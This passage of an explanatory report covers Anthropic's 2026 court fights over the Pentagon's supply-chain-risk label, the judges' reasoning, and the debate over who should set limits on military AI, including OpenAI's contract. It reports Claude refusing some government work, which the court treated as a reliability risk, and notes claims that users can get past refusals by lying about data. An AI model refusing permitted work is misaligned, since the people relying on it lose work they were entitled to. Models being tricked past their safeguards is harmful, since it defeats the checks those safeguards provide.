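Anthropic had less success in Washington. On 11 March it asked the appeals court to suspend the Section 4713 designation during the case, citing possible contract losses of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. On 8 April, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. Lin's first injunction had taken effect six days before the refusal, but it could not block the Section 4713 designation, so Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts.

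At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Henderson described Hegseth's decision as "a spectacular overreach".

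The court ruled against Anthropic on 25 September by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. His argument began with how Anthropic builds Claude. The company trains the model to follow a "constitution", a set of written principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom, and to refuse some tasks altogether, such as helping to make biological weapons. Katsas noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing work for government users. A dispute had then arisen over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. He concluded that the Pentagon could not be sure the model would perform as needed.

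He rejected the constitutional claims more briefly. The Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic that it was excluded and why, then given the company a fair chance to contest the decision. On retaliation, Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

### Why the courts disagreed

The rulings differ partly because the statutes are worded differently. Lin could rely on the word "adversary", which Section 4713 does not contain. Section 4713's phrase "otherwise manipulate" also seems to reach further than "otherwise subvert". Manipulation does not necessarily imply malice, so the phrase might cover a company that openly trains its model to refuse certain work. But that reading would make almost every AI developer a supply chain risk, since almost all of them train their models to refuse some requests.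 The phrase also ends a list that starts with sabotage, which suggests Congress had hostile acts in mind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own record described different threats, though he accepted that such records do not settle what a law means.

The judges read the same events very differently, and the statutes do not explain why. Lin treated the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a solved problem with a commercial model that the military did not use, while Katsas counted Claude's refusals of government work as evidence that it might fail again. Lin saw the conversation about the overseas operation as one employee's question that led to no action, but Katsas saw it as a dispute that left the Pentagon uncertain.

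The risk Katsas described comes from Claude's training, but the Pentagon's ultimatum was about contract terms. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", Claude would have had the same training and might still have refused a task. Testing reduces that danger but doesn't remove it, because no test covers every situation in a war. The risk is a sound reason to be careful about relying on Claude or any similar model, but a weaker reason to exclude a company for refusing to change its contract.

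The courts also judged different acts when they considered retaliation. Lin considered the designation together with the President's order and Hegseth's post, which were full of insults and went well beyond military procurement. The Washington court reviewed a formal procurement decision under Section 4713. A judge could, without contradiction, find that the posts were retaliatory and that the designation was not. But Lin also found retaliation in the reasoning behind the Section 3252 designation, which came from the same memorandum, so the rulings are still hard to reconcile on motive.

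The rulings also differed because the courts deferred to the Pentagon to different degrees. Both accepted that the Pentagon knows more than judges do about military risks, but Lin still asked for a concrete reason to expect sabotage and found none. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, the majority in Washington considered balancing the risks of a new technology part of the Secretary's job. Uncertainty about Claude therefore counted in the Pentagon's favor.

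### The rehearing petition and the state of both cases

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by all the court's active judges (en banc). Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of "hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice that Section 4713 requires, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions and with Lin's judgment.

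Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Those cases show that the court is willing to step in, but not how often it declines. The possible effect on other companies also helps Anthropic. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. *Hesai* may also help, because in that case the same court required notice before a designation unless the government could show a particular need for urgency.

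But federal appeals courts rarely rehear cases en banc, and their rules call the procedure "not favored". A majority of the active judges would have to vote for it. The conflict with Lin's judgment is a weak reason to rehear the case, since she is a trial judge and applied a different statute. The judges may also be reluctant to interfere with military purchasing. Even a victory would help Anthropic less than it would have in March, because the Pentagon has already replaced Claude and could still buy from someone else.

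As of early December 2026, the petition was the latest known step in the Washington case, and the Section 4713 exclusion remained in force. On 2 April, the government appealed Lin's first injunction in the San Francisco case to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. The August judgment has since replaced the injunction, and any appeal against it would also go to the Ninth Circuit, which does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit. If the Ninth Circuit upheld Lin's finding of retaliation while the Washington ruling stood, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to hear the dispute.

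## The arguments over who sets limits on military AI

Both courts ruled on how the government had treated Anthropic, and neither had to decide whether the officials who use military AI, the companies that build it, or Congress should set limits on it.

### Accountability and the "private veto"

The administration argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint must decide how the country fights. According to Fortune (2026), chief Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote before the February deadline that the department would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions.

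The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a pro-Trump think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that it cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". In his view, a supplier that can withhold or alter technology the military depends on creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. O’Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, added that the government may treat uncertainty alone about a supplier's conditions as a supply chain concern.

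One reply is that accountable officials had agreed to the two restrictions, though they may change their minds about a contract. Michael has pointed out that some of Anthropic's contracts dated from the Biden administration, but the Pentagon signed its $200 million agreement with the company under Trump.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. A veto normally lets someone block a particular decision as it arises. Both sides knew the two restrictions before any operation began. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a deployed model, so it could have responded to a violation only afterward, such as by suing or refusing to supply the next version.

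Michael's account of the missile question comes closer to a real veto, because the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic for an exception. He told Pirate Wires that the military would have 90 seconds to act, so the outcome could depend on whether Anthropic answered the phone. Anthropic denies proposing such a rule, and Michael left it out of remarks quoted by SecurityWeek, in which Anthropic simply granted the exception.

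He also objected that a list of exceptions would always be incomplete, because he could not predict every use the military might have for AI over the next 20 years. A defense official told Albergotti, "You can’t lead tactical ops by exception." An officer in the middle of a fight might have to judge whether a new use counted as lethal autonomous warfare, and might hold back when unsure.

The "all lawful uses" clause also requires someone to judge whether a use is lawful, but the Pentagon's own lawyers make that judgment, while a supplier can dispute the meaning of its contract. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that the restrictions covered "high-level usage areas" and gave Anthropic no part in operational decisions. That is true of clear cases, but in unclear ones Anthropic could at least have argued that a use was restricted, and the Pentagon did not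 want to have to answer that argument.

### Reliability and surveillance law

Anthropic objects to autonomous weapons mainly on the technical ground that Claude is not yet reliable enough. Amodei wrote in February that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he supported partially autonomous ones like those in Ukraine. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make its models more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

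A "lawful use" standard does not address this objection, because a lawful weapon can still fail. Testing could address it, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires realistic tests before deployment. The military knows more about battlefield conditions, while Anthropic knows more about how Claude fails. If reliability were the only issue, the two could agree on a test and drop the restriction once a model passed it.

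Amodei's objection to surveillance is mainly political, because it covers uses he accepted were legal. His main concern would remain even if Claude were perfectly accurate. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic also gave a technical reason, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans "than the user intended".

Michael answered that law and Pentagon policy already prohibit mass surveillance of Americans. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains why that depends on how mass surveillance is defined. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the government needs a warrant to make phone companies hand over a week of a person's location records, and in June 2026 the Court extended the rule to shorter periods. Agencies maintain that the rule does not apply to data they buy. Several branches of the military have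 reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. The Pentagon does not count such purchases as mass domestic surveillance.

Language models make this data more useful. Older tools linked records through shared details such as a name or phone number. A language model can also read messages and reports, infer a writer's politics, and search for people likely to attend a protest, though it may be wrong about them.

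So the Pentagon can promise to obey the law and still do much of what worries Amodei. But his argument is a reason to change the law, and AFPI's objection is strongest here, because Anthropic has no more authority than anyone else to decide what the law should be. Anthropic's defense is that it only declined to supply a product, and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another contractor.

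### The right to refuse

Many of Anthropic's supporters argued that the government could buy from someone else but could not punish the company for refusing. They took no position on whether its limits were wise. Four trade associations argued in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that technology companies will reconsider whether government work is worth the risk if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a security finding. Zeff reported in *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards* (2026) that more than 30 employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting the company.

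FIRE (2026), a free speech group, went further in a brief with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and others. They argued that Anthropic expresses its values through Claude's design, so the government was demanding that Anthropic change its speech when it demanded that the limits be removed. This argument is harder to defend than the one about punishment, because a customer who asks for a different product does not normally force anyone to speak, and the two restrictions were contract terms rather than something Claude said.

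Claude's published "constitution" does not close that gap. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) noted that Anthropic wrote it for general-access models and said that military versions would not necessarily be trained on it. This also weakens the Washington court's use of the document as evidence of how Claude would behave for the Pentagon.

Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, took the opposite view. He said he would have acted even more forcefully than the Pentagon did, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). Claude also reached the military inside other companies' products, which is a practical reason to do more than end Anthropic's own contract. That reason justifies removing Claude from those products, but not Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from using it in unrelated work.

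### The Minab strike and the limits' narrow scope

Other critics thought Anthropic had refused too little. Amnesty International said that an unlawful US attack on a school in Minab during the war with Iran killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Abiri cited press reports that the military was using Claude in Maven to assess intelligence and identify targets in that war.

In a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg, Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether Claude had played a part in the Minab strike. If it had, he said, its use would not have crossed the company's red lines. He was reading the restriction correctly, because it covers weapons that act without human involvement, and a person who approves a target suggested by Claude is involved.

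The restriction doesn't specify how carefully that person must check. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, warned of human control "in name only". His example was Lavender, an Israeli targeting system whose operators spent less than a minute on each target it generated. There is no public evidence that anyone used Claude that way at Minab, but Anthropic's terms would have allowed it. The surveillance restriction is also narrow. It protects only Americans, and Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

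Anthropic could have asked for broader limits, such as a minimum standard of human review for every strike. That would have involved it in ordinary targeting decisions and made the charge of a "private veto" much more accurate. The narrow limits were easier to defend as a supplier's terms, but they did not restrict most military uses of Claude.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published a day after the President's order, includes part of the company's new contract and lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two closely match Anthropic's, but OpenAI's contract handles them differently.

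| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data (wording added 2 March) |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, cloud hosting, OpenAI's own safety filters and security-cleared staff |

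Laperruque asked why the Pentagon had accepted red lines from OpenAI that it had just rejected from Anthropic. The wording of OpenAI's agreement largely explains why. OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", and the original terms mainly restated existing law and policy. The weapons clause, for instance, prohibits nothing beyond what the Pentagon's own rules already prohibit.

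OpenAI sought the 2 March addition after criticism from the public and its own employees. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The addition went further by covering personal data bought from companies, which the government believes it may lawfully use. The Pentagon therefore accepted a limit on a lawful use from OpenAI days after refusing to give Anthropic one.

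That limit has gaps. It applies to "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, but the government generally treats Americans' records in a bulk purchase as incidental. Laperruque's example was location data that US Special Operations Command bought from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were American, the military would have acquired records on nearly a million Americans without deliberately tracking any. The government has also long argued that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. The Pentagon agreed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate contract. Laperruque considered this a meaningful limit, but asked whether those agencies could get another part of the department to run a task for them.

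Amodei attacked the deal in a 1,600-word memo to his staff, which leaked on 4 March. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, he called safeguards of this kind "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He wrote that a model cannot detect whether a human is supervising a weapon or whether the data it is given belongs to Americans, and that users can get around its refusals by lying about the data. He added that Hegseth could single-handedly change the Pentagon's policy on human control.

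In the memo, Amodei also wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". If so, the talks failed more over purchased data than over weapons. But this is one side's account, and in the same memo Amodei accused OpenAI of lying and blamed the dispute partly on Anthropic's failure to donate to Trump. He apologized for the memo's tone on 5 March and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". Altman responded indirectly, saying it was "bad for society" when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*.

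OpenAI had already answered several of these points. It said the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published extract only partly supports this, because it gives a date for the weapons directive but not for the policy on human control. OpenAI also argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, while its models would stay in the cloud. Keeping the models in the cloud makes such use harder, but they could still send targets to a weapon over a network.

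OpenAI's better argument was that other companies had relied mainly on usage policies, while it could run and update its own filters. This was a fair criticism of Anthropic, because users who can deceive a model about its data can also break a contract that nobody can monitor.

But those filters give OpenAI more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic ever had with Claude Gov. Michael had said on a podcast that he feared "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" during a future raid (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI's arrangement carries that risk too. The Pentagon seems to have cared more about who defined the limits than about who could technically enforce them, although an OpenAI official said in March that the safeguards were still under negotiation.

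### Procurement rules, bills and replaceable models

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to deploy their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Anthropic's refusal could prevent uses of Claude that the company opposed, but it could not stop the Pentagon from using another model.

The General Services Administration considered a similar rule for the contracts it manages. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". According to the law firm Baker Botts, the clause would also have overridden conflicting commercial terms, including suppliers' safety policies. In June the agency published a revised proposal that pulled back from that license (Crowell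 & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The new version focuses on protecting government data. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) noted that it would still bind AI developers that have no direct contract with the government.

On 5 June, Trump also replaced the Biden administration's rules on AI in national security. Just Security found that his memorandum requires agencies to respect civil liberties and privacy law but does not explain how. The memorandum left the details to a framework planned for September.

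Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, proposed reducing the Pentagon's dependence on its suppliers by putting commercial models behind government-owned software. The software would choose a model for each task, keep records, and require a person to approve any serious action. If one company refused a task or withdrew its model, the military could switch to another. Wei and Shu did not build or test such a system, and a replacement model might perform worse. If the system worked, the government would have less reason to fear a supplier's conditions or punish the supplier for them, but the question of what the military should be allowed to do would remain.

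Abiri argued that legislatures, treaties and the public should settle this last question, and that the answer should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". He pointed to a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans help write principles for a model. Their list overlapped with the company's own by only about half. The experiment shows that public views can differ from a developer's, but it concerned a general chatbot, and a survey cannot bind the Pentagon. The Cato Institute (2026) also wanted Congress to decide, arguing that the Constitution gives it the authority.

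Congress has come closest to acting on the government's purchase of data. In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies, including the Pentagon, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate did not take it up. A similar bipartisan bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending in July 2026. Such a law would address much of Amodei's objection to "all lawful uses" by making some of the surveillance he feared unlawful, but it would not affect autonomous weapons.
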